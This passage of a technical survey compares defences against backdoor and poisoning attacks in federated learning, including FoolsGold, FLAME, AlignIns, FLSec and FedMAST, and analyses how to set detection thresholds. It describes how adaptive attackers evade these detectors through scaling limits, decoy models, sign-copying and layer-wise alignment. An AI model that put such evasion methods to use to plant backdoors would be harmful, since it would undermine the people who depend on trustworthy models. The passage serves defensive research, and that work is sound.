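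A length test exposes attackers who scale up their updates, such as the one that sent (5.0, 1.0), but it ignores direction. It passes (0.7, −0.7) and would also pass (−1.0, −0.2), the exact opposite of the honest mean. An attacker can also easily control length. In the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, the malicious client repeatedly pulls its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model during training.

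Honest updates also get shorter as the model converges, as *FLAME* (2021) found on three datasets. A fixed length limit that suits the early rounds is therefore too loose later, and many detectors use the median length in the current round instead.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, recommend adding the Manhattan length, $\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|$. This length helps separate concentrated changes from diffuse ones. An update that changes one parameter by 1 and one that changes 100 parameters by 0.1 both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their Manhattan lengths are 1 and 10. Huang, Li and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that Euclidean distances lose their meaning in high dimensions, because the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far away. This is a weaker reason, because the same problem affects the Manhattan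 length. For random vectors, the gap between the largest and smallest length grows like $\sqrt d$ under the Manhattan measure and stays roughly constant under the Euclidean one. But typical Manhattan lengths grow in proportion to $d$, and typical Euclidean lengths in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the gap shrinks equally fast relative to the lengths themselves.

Distance from the reference r combines length and direction:

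$$\lVert \Delta_i - r \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. It can expose both scaled and misdirected updates, but it does not distinguish between them, and that causes trouble when honest clients vary in only one of the two ways. An honest client that trains for twice as many steps might send (2.0, 0.4), which is 1.02 away from the mean. A distance limit that admits this client also admits (0.7, −0.7), which is only 0.95 away. A direction test separates the two easily.

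### Direction

The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity, $\cos\theta_i$, which FLTrust also uses for its trust scores. It exposes clients that train towards a goal the others do not share. According to *FLAME*, the angle is large when an attacker poisons much of its data or trains on the poisoned data for many epochs. Cosine similarity ignores scaling, so the update (5.0, 1.0) gets a perfect score and only a length or distance test catches it. An attacker can also reduce the angle by mixing honest training into its update. For example, the average of the update (0.7, −0.7) and the honest mean is only 28° away from the mean.

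Some detectors compute the cosine between whole models instead of updates. Suppose the shared model is (10, 10). Adding the honest mean gives (11.0, 10.2), and adding (0.7, −0.7) gives (10.7, 9.3). These two models are less than 2° apart, although the updates are 56° apart. Adding the scaled update gives (15, 11), which is almost 7° from the honest model. Unlike the cosine between updates, the cosine between whole models therefore changes with scaling, and in this example scaling changes it more than the wrong direction does. The published formulas for FLAME and Multi-Metrics, the detector from Huang and colleagues, use whole models.

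### Signs of the largest parameters

Cosine depends mostly on the largest differences, so a backdoor that makes small changes to many parameters may barely affect it. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, therefore also count signs. For each parameter, the clients vote on whether it should rise or fall, which gives a vector of majority signs,

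$$p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i)\Big).$$

The statistic for client i is the share of its k largest parameters whose sign matches the vote:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\big\lVert (\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i) - p)\odot \mathrm{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\big\rVert_0 .$$

Here $\mathrm{Top}_k$ is a mask with a 1 for each of the k parameters that the client changed most and a 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Xu and colleagues use the top 30% of parameters because the signs of the many unimportant parameters are mostly noise.

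In the example, (1.0, −0.2) has a cosine of 0.92, but only half of its signs match. But with k = 1, the test checks only the first parameter, whose sign matches, so the update passes. The sign test also ignores size, so (5.0, 1.0) passes too.

### The last layer

In a classifier, the last layer has one row of parameters for each class. For one training example with last-layer input h, under the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the row of class c is

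$$g_c = (q_c - y_c)\,h,$$

where $q_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class c, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If an attacker relabels a handwritten 1 as a 7, only two rows of this gradient change: h is added to the row for 1 and subtracted from the row for 7. The last layer can thus reveal wrong labels that would be hard to see among millions of other parameters.

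Detectors that focus on the last layer measure the length of its update, its share of the total update length, or the cosine similarity between two clients' last-layer updates. These measures can miss a backdoor if an attacker hides it in earlier layers and keeps the last layer close to normal.

### Spectral and cross-round patterns

A detector can also treat one layer's update as a matrix and compute its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, use two summaries of them, the share of the largest value and the entropy:

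$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

Singular values of 3 and 1 give R = 0.75 and H = 0.56. Values of 2 and 2 give R = 0.5 and H = 0.69; the lower R and higher H reflect a more evenly spread change. These statistics can help detect a poisoned update that resembles honest ones in length and direction but distributes its changes differently. Multiplying the matrix by any nonzero number leaves R and H the same, so an honest update has the same values as a scaled copy or its exact reverse.

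A small deviation may be invisible in one round but clear over many. Subramanian and colleagues keep a running average for each client,

$$D_i \leftarrow 0.7\,D_i + 0.3\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the client's spectral score in the current round. If an honest client's scores vary independently from round to round, averaging five of them in this way cuts their standard deviation by slightly more than half. A steady deviation keeps its full size. The average ignores attackers whose deviations change sign and cancel out, and it cannot follow a client that returns under a new identity.

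### FoolsGold

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence against an attacker who joins training under many false identities, called sybils. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held images of one digit, and the attacker labelled 1s as 7s. With plain averaging, one malicious client caused the model to read 36% of 1s as 7s, and two caused it to read 96% as 7s because they outnumbered the only honest client with 1s.

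FoolsGold gives each client a weight that depends on how closely its updates resemble those of the most similar other client. It needs neither a clean dataset nor an honest majority.

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_i^t$.
2. It computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories, and each client's highest value, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$. For neural networks, it uses only the last layer.
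3. If client j has a closer match than client i ($v_j > v_i$), the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
4. It sets $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides all these values by the largest one.
5. It converts them into weights with

$$a_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right),$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. (This κ is a tuning parameter, set to 1 in the experiments.)

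Suppose two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.2 with both. Step 3 lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.04. Step 4 gives the honest client a score of 1 and each sybil a score of 0.05, which step 5 converts to weights of 1 and 0. When the largest value in step 4 is close to 1, a client keeps full weight if its similarity is below about 0.38 and loses all its weight at about 0.62.

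Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews, usually with five sybils. FoolsGold also stopped 990 sybils in a system with 10 honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice sending similar updates. In the main experiments, it compared updates from one round at a time, without the history in step 1. In a separate test with very noisy updates, it needed the history to stop the attack.

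FoolsGold was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Two sybils can add a random vector to one malicious update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. This attack worked when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but failed when it compared fewer than 10% of them, chosen for their influence on the model's predictions. When it compared only 1%, honest clients began to look alike and accuracy suffered. In another attack, sybils sent poison only in rounds when their histories were dissimilar enough. With a strict limit on similarity, the attacker needed at least 10 sybils for each honest client with data from the attacked class, so an attacker with enough identities could still succeed.

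Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation in large systems, since 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. The server must also store a history for every client. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies both requirements as limits on how far FoolsGold can scale. Fung and colleagues measured less than 1.5 seconds per run of the algorithm with up to 50 clients.

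### When resemblance means honesty and when it means collusion

Krum trusts updates that have close neighbours, while FoolsGold penalises them. Each can fail completely where the other works.

Suppose four honest clients hold different kinds of data and each changes a different parameter, so their updates are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Two sybils both send (−1, 0, 0, 0). With f = 2, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The sybils score 0 + 2 = 2 and the honest clients score 2 + 2 = 4, so Krum returns the malicious update, which has the lowest score. FoolsGold gives the sybils no weight, because the cosine similarity between their updates is 1, and gives the honest clients full weight.

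Suppose four honest clients hold the same kind of data and all send (1, 0, 0, 0), while one attacker sends (−1, 0, 0, 0). With f = 1, the honest clients score 0 under Krum and the attacker scores 8, so Krum returns an honest update. FoolsGold gives the honest clients no weight, so the attacker alone determines the new model.

Even clients with similar data send different updates, because each trains on random batches of examples. In tests with five sybils and ten honest clients, Fung and colleagues found attack success below 1% even when every honest client drew its data uniformly from all classes. But adding up updates over many rounds could make honest clients look alike. If the random part of an update is three times as long as the part that honest clients share, two honest updates have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the shared direction stays the same for 100 rounds, their histories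 have a cosine of about 100/(100 + 9) = 0.92, and FoolsGold would reject both clients.

In *FLAME*'s experiments, FoolsGold reduced a backdoor's success to 0% on Reddit comments, where each client held a different user's writing, but left it at 100% on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random set of images. This is consistent with FoolsGold needing honest clients to have different data, but the method also failed on network traffic from different household devices. Krum left success at 100% on all three datasets. FoolsGold also needs the attackers to resemble each other. When Xu and colleagues tested it on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, it cut the success of Neurotoxin, which confines all malicious updates to the same parameters, to below 4%. A distributed attack, in which each malicious client trained on a different piece of the trigger, still succeeded on 42% to 64% of triggered inputs.

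Krum's assumption is reasonable when clients have similar data and only a small minority are attackers, as with hospitals that record the same measurements on similar patients. FoolsGold suits large open systems in which users' data differ and an attacker can easily create accounts. It is poorly suited to a small group of verified organisations, where a single compromised member is the more likely threat. Fung and colleagues also combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which they set to remove one client. The combination stopped five sybils and a single attacker at the same time, which neither method did alone.

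### FLAME

FLAME looks for a majority of clients whose models point in a similar direction. It then limits whatever malicious influence remains.

1. The server computes the cosine distance, one minus the cosine, between every pair of client models.
2. It groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves isolated points out. The minimum cluster size is n/2 + 1, so there can be only one cluster. The server drops every client outside it.
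3. It computes the median length $S_t$ of all n updates, including those it has dropped, and shortens any longer update that remains to this length.
4. It averages the remaining updates with equal weights, because clients could lie about how much data they have.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

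The constants ε and δ come from differential privacy, a guarantee that a few training examples can barely change the distribution of models that training could produce. The proof that enough noise removes a backdoor covers only linear models, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

Earlier detectors sorted clients into two groups and dropped the smaller one. This removes honest clients when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also exploit it by sending some models that differ greatly from the rest as decoys, which form the smaller group and leave the backdoored models grouped with the honest ones. FLAME can label both the decoys and the backdoored models as outliers.

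The filtering and clipping reduce the noise FLAME needs. In a test on device traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 54%. After filtering and clipping, 0.01 was enough and accuracy was 100%.

FLAME's main experiments used Reddit comments, CIFAR-10 and device traffic. Against the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues that penalises unusual updates, FLAME reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three datasets, from 82% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the others. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its level without an attack. On CIFAR-10, FLAME also cut the success rate of a PGD attack from 56% to 0.5%, and that of an edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, from 43% to 4%. Accuracy in these two tests was four to five points lower than with no defence. In tests where 25% to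 60% of clients were malicious, FLAME worked only when they were a minority.

The FLAME paper's "true positive rate" is usually called precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious. In a test with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and up to eight different backdoors, FLAME caught every malicious client with a precision of 95.2%, so it must have flagged 42 clients, two of them honest. The threat model assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. In one of the paper's tests with such an attacker, the clustering caught no malicious clients, and only the clipping and noise stopped the backdoor.

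### Multi-Metrics

Huang and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can suppress one measure more easily than three. For each client, Multi-Metrics computes the Manhattan length and the Euclidean length of the update, and the cosine between the model before and after training. For each measure, it adds up the differences between this client and all the others, which gives a vector $x_i$ of three sums. The client's score is

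$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x_i},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors across the clients in the round. The server averages the updates that diverge least from the rest.

Dividing by the covariance matrix puts the three measures on a common scale, so the one with the largest numbers does not dominate. It also avoids counting the same difference twice when the two lengths rise and fall together. The weight of each measure changes from round to round. If honest clients vary widely in length but little in direction, a difference in direction counts for more. Attackers also affect the weights, because the covariance includes their updates. A group of attackers that stands out in one measure raises that measure's variance, which reduces its weight.

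Huang and colleagues tested Multi-Metrics on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, among other data. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence fully, takes part in every round and controls up to half of the clients. The attack they considered hardest, an edge-case attack combined with PGD, succeeded 3.06% of the time. Xu and colleagues, who developed a competing detector, found that Multi-Metrics did much worse against simpler attacks. With 20% malicious clients and identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, backdoors triggered by a small image patch succeeded 41% to 94% of the time, depending on how much data the attackers poisoned.

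### AlignIns

AlignIns, the detector from Xu and colleagues, tests direction in two ways and leaves length until afterwards.

1. The server computes the cosine between each client's update and the current shared model, $\cos(\Delta_i, w_t)$.
2. It computes the sign statistic $\rho_i$ from the client's largest 30% of parameters.
3. It standardises both values by subtracting the median across clients and dividing by the standard deviation. A client passes only if both results lie between −1 and 1.
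4. It shortens any remaining update that exceeds their median length, and averages them.

Both tests are two-sided, so they also reject clients that agree too well. An attacker that copies the majority sign for every parameter gets $\rho_i = 1$, which honest clients do not reach.

The limits are strict. If honest values followed a normal distribution, each test would reject 32% of honest updates, and two independent tests would together reject 53%. When Subramanian and colleagues ran AlignIns with the same limits, it rejected 52% to 65% of honest updates, depending on the attack.

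Xu and colleagues mainly tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes). The malicious clients usually poisoned half of their data. With heterogeneous data, the average success rate of three backdoor attacks was 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100 under AlignIns, compared with 54% and 99% under plain averaging. A perfect filter would have given almost the same rates. Without an attack, AlignIns lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

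When they removed parts of the method, attack success on CIFAR-10 changed as follows.

| Parts used | Identically distributed data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine test only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both tests | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both tests and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With similar clients, either test alone was enough to stop the backdoor. With heterogeneous clients, the backdoor still worked almost half the time when both tests were used, and adding the clipping step lowered that rate. Clipping does not identify attackers, so the backdoor's low success rate under the full method does not mean that the two tests identified them.

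In these tests the attacker did not know the defence. Xu and colleagues also tried two attackers who knew it. One copied the signs of a random honest update and the other copied the majority signs, and neither exceeded 2.4% success. Both imitated only the signs, whereas a more careful attacker would aim for typical values of both statistics.

### FLSec

FLSec uses only the last layer. Yang, Gu and He, in *Towards defending adaptive backdoor attacks in Federated Learning*, define a client's GradScore as the length of the gradient of its loss with respect to the last layer's parameters,

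$$\mathrm{GradScore}_i = \lVert \nabla_{\text{last}}\, \ell_i \rVert_2 .$$

When the shared model is close to convergence, it already fits the honest clients' data, so their gradients are small. A malicious client is still training the model to do something new, so its gradient is larger, and the gradient grows with the share of poisoned data. The server ranks clients by GradScore, a measure of gradient size, and drops those with the highest scores (half of all clients by default).

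The server must either work out this gradient from the update or let the client report it, and a malicious client could report a small one. The explanation also depends on convergence. Yang and colleagues turned on FLSec after 10 rounds for handwritten digits and loan records, and after 200 rounds for CIFAR-10.

When one client in ten was malicious, FLSec reduced the success rate of a scaled-up attack from 99.8% to 0.4% on triggered digits and from 98.1% to 0% on loan records. The success rate on digits stayed at about 0% when four clients in ten were malicious and attacked in every round. On CIFAR-10, FLSec weakened distributed triggers but did not stop them. Because FLSec removes a fixed share of clients, its default setting would drop at least four honest clients in a round where one client in ten is malicious.

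The attacker in these tests knew how the server combined updates and could weaken its attack to make it harder to detect. But its stealth objective kept its model's direction close to the shared model's and did nothing to reduce GradScore. The experiments therefore test FLSec against an attacker adapted to evade cosine detectors, not one adapted to evade FLSec itself.

### FedMAST

FedMAST (Subramanian et al., September 2026) combines most of these statistics. It computes 22 features of each update, including its length, its distance from the round's mean, several cosines, sign agreement in the last layer, the share of the update in that layer, and spectral measures.

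1. The server standardises each feature x within the round,

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{med}(x)}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}(x)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation from the median. A few extreme clients affect it much less than they affect a standard deviation.

2. It divides the features into five families, averages the two largest deviations in each and takes the highest result as the round score.
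3. It computes a pair score, the largest value of $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$ over four fixed pairs of features. One pair combines the distance from past updates with the size of the change in a late layer. An attacker that makes a smaller overall change but concentrates it there can still get a high score.
4. It computes a history score by comparing the client's deviations with those of updates that it accepted earlier.
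5. It flags a client if at least two of these three scores are too high.
6. It tracks a running average of each client's spectral score and can flag a client on this evidence alone, once the client has taken part five times.
7. If the round as a whole looks suspicious, it replaces averaging with the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates and does not add them to its history.

The spectral score in step 6 is the standardised entropy minus the standardised share of the largest singular value. The score keeps its sign, so only updates whose singular values are spread more evenly than usual count as suspicious.

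The main experiments divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and sampled 10 per round, one to four of them malicious. Across six attacks, the attack success rate averaged 0.9% to 2.6% over the last 100 rounds. The share of malicious updates that exceeded each limit shows why several statistics were needed.

| Attack | Round score | Pair score | History score | Spectral drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | 87% | 91% | 86% | 65% |
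| Layer-wise gradient alignment | 2% | 1% | 2% | 89% |
| 3DFed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CovertLayers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The layer-wise gradient alignment attack matches the honest direction in each layer separately, and it evaded almost every measure except the spectral average. Without that average, recall against this attack fell from 99.7% to 30%, and attack success rose from 1.2% to 24%. The spectral average caught none of the updates from 3DFed, a coordinated attack that uses decoy models. As with AlignIns, detection was only part of the protection, since FedMAST also used the median instead of the mean to combine updates in 98% of rounds during the gradient alignment attack.

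These experiments started with a history of 50 rounds without attackers. In one test without that history, a constrain-and-scale attacker was active from the first round. FedMAST accepted the attacker's updates in the first two rounds, when attack success reached about 20%, and rejected all 98 that followed. When gradient alignment attackers made up half of the clients in each round, attack success averaged 8% and ended at 14%.

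Subramanian and colleagues built an attacker, CovertLayers, that knows the method. It trains its own models to estimate what honest updates look like, then adjusts the length, direction and layer distribution of its update to match. With one such client in ten, attack success was 0.95%. But CovertLayers hid its updates poorly, since the round, pair and history scores each exceeded their limits for nearly every malicious update. Subramanian and colleagues did not test an attacker that optimises against the spectral average.

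FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, and it repeatedly rejected updates from the same clients. In a test with more heterogeneous data, it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients, compared with 19% from the rest. The five clients had label mixes much like everyone else's, so an operator could not have used labels to identify them in advance.

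## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Once every client has a score, a detector needs a threshold to turn scores into flags, and the operator has to decide what to do with the flagged clients. Suppose ten clients get these scores, where a higher score means a more unusual update:

1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 5.0, 5.0

The last two clients are malicious, and any threshold between 1.2 and 5.0 separates them from the rest. Most detectors compute a new threshold from the scores in each round, because honest updates shrink during training and a threshold fixed beforehand, say at 3, would become too loose.

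### Thresholds from the round's own scores

A common rule flags any score more than three standard deviations above the mean. The ten scores have a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 1.60, so the threshold is 1.81 + 3 × 1.60 ≈ 6.6, and neither malicious client is flagged. Without their two scores, the threshold would have been 1.4. This effect, in which outliers inflate the standard deviation and so go undetected, is called masking.

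Masking gets worse as attackers become more numerous. For f of n clients all to score more than λ standard deviations above the mean, λ must be below

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{f}},$$

however extreme their scores are. This limit is 3 for one attacker among ten, 2 for two and 1.22 for four. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give a maximum of 2.85 for a single outlier among ten, because they divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. A three-standard-deviation rule can therefore never flag anyone in a round of ten clients.

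One recommendation is to standardise scores with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), as FedMAST does, and flag values above 3.5. In the example, the median is 1.05 and the MAD is 0.10. Each malicious client's score is 3.95 above the median, which gives a standardised score of 3.95 / (1.4826 × 0.10) ≈ 27, while the highest among honest clients is 1.0. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of standard deviations when scores follow a normal distribution.

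Another rule uses the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the scores. It flags any score that exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the quartiles). Here the quartiles are 1.0 and 1.2, so the limit is 1.5. This rule tolerates fewer attackers than the median does. If the client that scored 1.2 were also malicious and scored 5.0, the upper quartile would be 5.0.

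| Rule | Limit with two malicious clients | Limit with three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Upper quartile plus 1.5 interquartile ranges | 1.5 | 11.0 |

Rules that resist masking still produce false alarms. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the quartile rule, applied in both directions, flags at least one value in 20% of samples of ten normally distributed values and in 52% of samples of 100. Widening the limit to three interquartile ranges reduces these figures to 2.6% and 0.3%. The chance of a false alarm under the three-standard-deviation rule also depends on the number of clients. A single normally distributed value has a 0.135% chance of exceeding that limit, but the largest of 100 has a 12.6% chance.

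Clustering needs no numerical limit. On the ten scores, k-means with two clusters separates the malicious clients perfectly, but it also produces two clusters when nobody is attacking. The best split of the eight honest scores separates 0.8 and 0.9 from the six higher scores, so a detector that flags the higher cluster would flag six honest clients. FLDetector guards against this by first testing whether there is more than one cluster. Trusting the tightest cluster among the ten scores would select the attackers, since their scores are identical. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) identifies the same weakness in defences based on Krum.

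### CustodianFL

If the threshold is low enough to avoid masking, it flags many honest clients when there is no attack. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid these false positives with CustodianFL, a detector that applies its threshold only in suspicious rounds.

1. The server computes the cosine between each client's model and the last shared model, and between the client's model and its own previous one. If any cosine is below 0.5, the round is suspicious.
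2. In a suspicious round, the server measures each model's distance from the last shared model. It removes every model whose distance exceeds the mean by more than λ standard deviations.

Both stages use only the second-to-last layer to save computation. A variant designed to counter attackers who know the defence uses all the parameters. It also replaces the last shared model with a reference that the server computes from the current round using Multi-Krum.

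Han and colleagues call the second stage a "3σ rule", but their default is λ = 0.5. That value did best of the six they tested, from 0.5 to 3, with four malicious clients out of ten. A low value was necessary because of masking. With their definition of the standard deviation, four attackers among ten can't all exceed the mean by more than 1.16 standard deviations. With λ = 0.5, the rule caught every client that sent random parameters and flagged no honest ones.

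They also prove that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of flagging an honest client is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

This is 0.15% for λ = 3 but 70% for λ = 0.5, although the exact probability for λ = 0.5 is 31%. The normal distribution also poorly describes a round that contains a separate group of attackers. In the example with ten scores, λ = 0.5 gives a limit of 2.65, which flags exactly the two malicious clients. With only the eight honest clients, the limit would be 1.07 and the rule would flag three of them.

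The first stage therefore has to identify rounds without attackers. With a cosine limit of 0.5, it did so correctly at least 93% of the time when four clients in ten were malicious. These tests used random parameters and model replacement, which change a model drastically. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and a small malicious update turns a whole model by far less than that. The second stage runs only if a client crosses the limit, so small malicious updates alone would not trigger it.

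Han and colleagues raised λ to 2 for a label-flipping attack by one client in ten. This raises the limit and so flags fewer clients, although they describe it as a tighter boundary.

### Thresholds from separate scores

If the server sets the threshold using scores from updates it knows are honest, attackers cannot move it. Suppose the server has 19 such scores and flags a client only if the client's score exceeds all of them. An honest client's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so the false positive rate is at most 1/20, or 5%. Lowering the rate to 1% takes 99 scores.

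This is the idea behind conformal prediction, which is normally used to attach error guarantees to a model's predictions. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) notes that the method assumes only that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, so the scores need not be normally distributed. But the guarantee fails if attackers supply some of the calibration scores. When *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* tested this on a model's predictions, even a small fraction of malicious clients reduced the share of correct prediction sets to well below the 90% target.

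For clients that train without a server, *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) limits the number of false flags rather than their rate. With high probability, its rule flags at most $2m_f$ honest neighbours, where $m_f$ is a parameter of the method. The proof requires $m_f$ to be large and the number of malicious neighbours to be at most a fixed multiple of $m_f$, so the guarantee is of little use to a client with only three neighbours.

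### SD-CSFL

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026), in *SD-CSFL*, apply conformal prediction to detecting malicious clients. They generate images with Stable Diffusion, from prompts refined with ChatGPT, so the server needs no client data. For CIFAR-10 they made 14,523 such images. The server runs each client's model on a class-balanced sample of them and computes the average entropy of its predictions,

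$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k} P_{jk}\ln P_{jk},$$

where $P_{jk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class k for image j, and N is the number of images. A model that is certain about every image scores 0. A backdoor tends to make the model less certain on clean images, which raises its score.

The operator chooses a false positive budget δ. The server accepts clients whose scores lie between the δ/2 and 1 − δ/2 quantiles of all scores in the round, and flags the rest. The main experiments use δ = 0.60, so the server accepts only clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles. With 30 clients, it flags about 18 in every round, even when all of them are honest.

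Alharbi and colleagues state that if the honest clients are approximately exchangeable, the false positive rate in a round will not exceed δ, whatever the distribution of scores. They rely on the general theory of conformal prediction and do not prove this for their rule. Exchangeability among honest clients is not enough, because the server uses synthetic images to produce the scores but sets the threshold from the clients under examination, including the attackers. Suppose δ is 60% and 12 of 30 clients are malicious, with scores closer to the median than those of any honest client. The attackers take all 12 accepted places, and the server flags all 18 honest clients, a false positive rate of 100%. If every client is honest, the bound holds on average, but clients with unusual data could still receive most of the flags.

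In tests on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.9) with 40% malicious clients, they report:

| Budget δ | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 27% |

These rates don't match the published rule. With δ = 0.60, the rule flags about 18 of 30 clients. If those include all 12 malicious ones, the other six are honest, which is a false positive rate of 33%, not 17%. With δ = 0.25, it flags about eight clients, too few to catch 75% of the malicious ones.

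The defence also weakened as the share of malicious clients grew. In an appendix, Alharbi and colleagues test it on more heterogeneous data (α = 0.5) against A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to the shared model. Attack success stayed below 20% when a fifth of the clients were malicious, but reached 40% with two fifths and about 60% with three fifths.

### Why many flags are false

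Even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly honest clients if attackers are rare. Suppose one client in ten is malicious, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%. On average, each round produces 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 flags on the malicious client and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 flags on honest clients, so half of all flags are false. In general, if R is the recall and P the false positive rate, the precision is

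$$\frac{R f}{R f + P\,(n-f)}.$$

With the same recall and false positive rate, the share of false flags depends heavily on how common attackers are.

| Share of malicious clients | Share of flags on honest clients |
|---|---|
| 40% | 14% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Published tests commonly make 10% to 40% of clients malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that the literature assumes unrealistic percentages of compromised clients. If so, these tests make flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. If 1% of clients are malicious, getting 90% of flags right at the same recall requires a false positive rate of 0.1%.

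Checking for signs of an attack before running the detector, as CustodianFL does, can raise precision. Suppose a single malicious client joins nine honest ones in 5% of rounds, and all other rounds have ten honest clients. Running the detector above in every round gives a precision of about 4%. If a first stage correctly classifies 93% of rounds with an attacker and 93% of rounds without one, and its errors are independent of the detector's, precision rises to 28%, so most flags are still false.

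### Clients with rare data

Detectors most often falsely flag clients whose data differ from everyone else's. If the two clients that scored 5.0 were hospitals treating a rare disease, every rule that caught the attackers would also flag the hospitals.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed this with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 does not contain. They divided the photographs between an attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round and so their updates had similar neighbours.

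When a defence rejects honest clients with unusual data, the model loses what it could have learned only from them. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave one of 90 honest clients 588 extra images of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum kept a backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the shared model performed poorly on WOW planes. Plain averaging produced a model that did better on these planes but let the backdoor in. Overall accuracy can hide such a loss, because the affected images make up only a small part of a typical test set.

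Excluding honest clients with unusual data can also help an attacker. When honest clients held some of the attacker's unusual images with correct labels, their training partly erased the backdoor, and the attack weakened as their share of the images grew. A detector that rejects these clients but misses the attacker removes the updates that would have weakened the backdoor. Wang and colleagues observed that Krum could strengthen an attack in this way.

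### FedDLAD

*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) assumes that some of its initial flags will be wrong and tries to correct them before combining the updates.

1. The server computes the cosine distances between the clients' models. It scores each client with the connectivity-based outlier factor, which measures how weakly a point connects to its nearest neighbours, and divides the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
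2. For each parameter, it applies the quartile rule to the updates from both groups. It reverses the sign of any value outside the limits.
3. It averages the trusted group's adjusted updates to form a reference.
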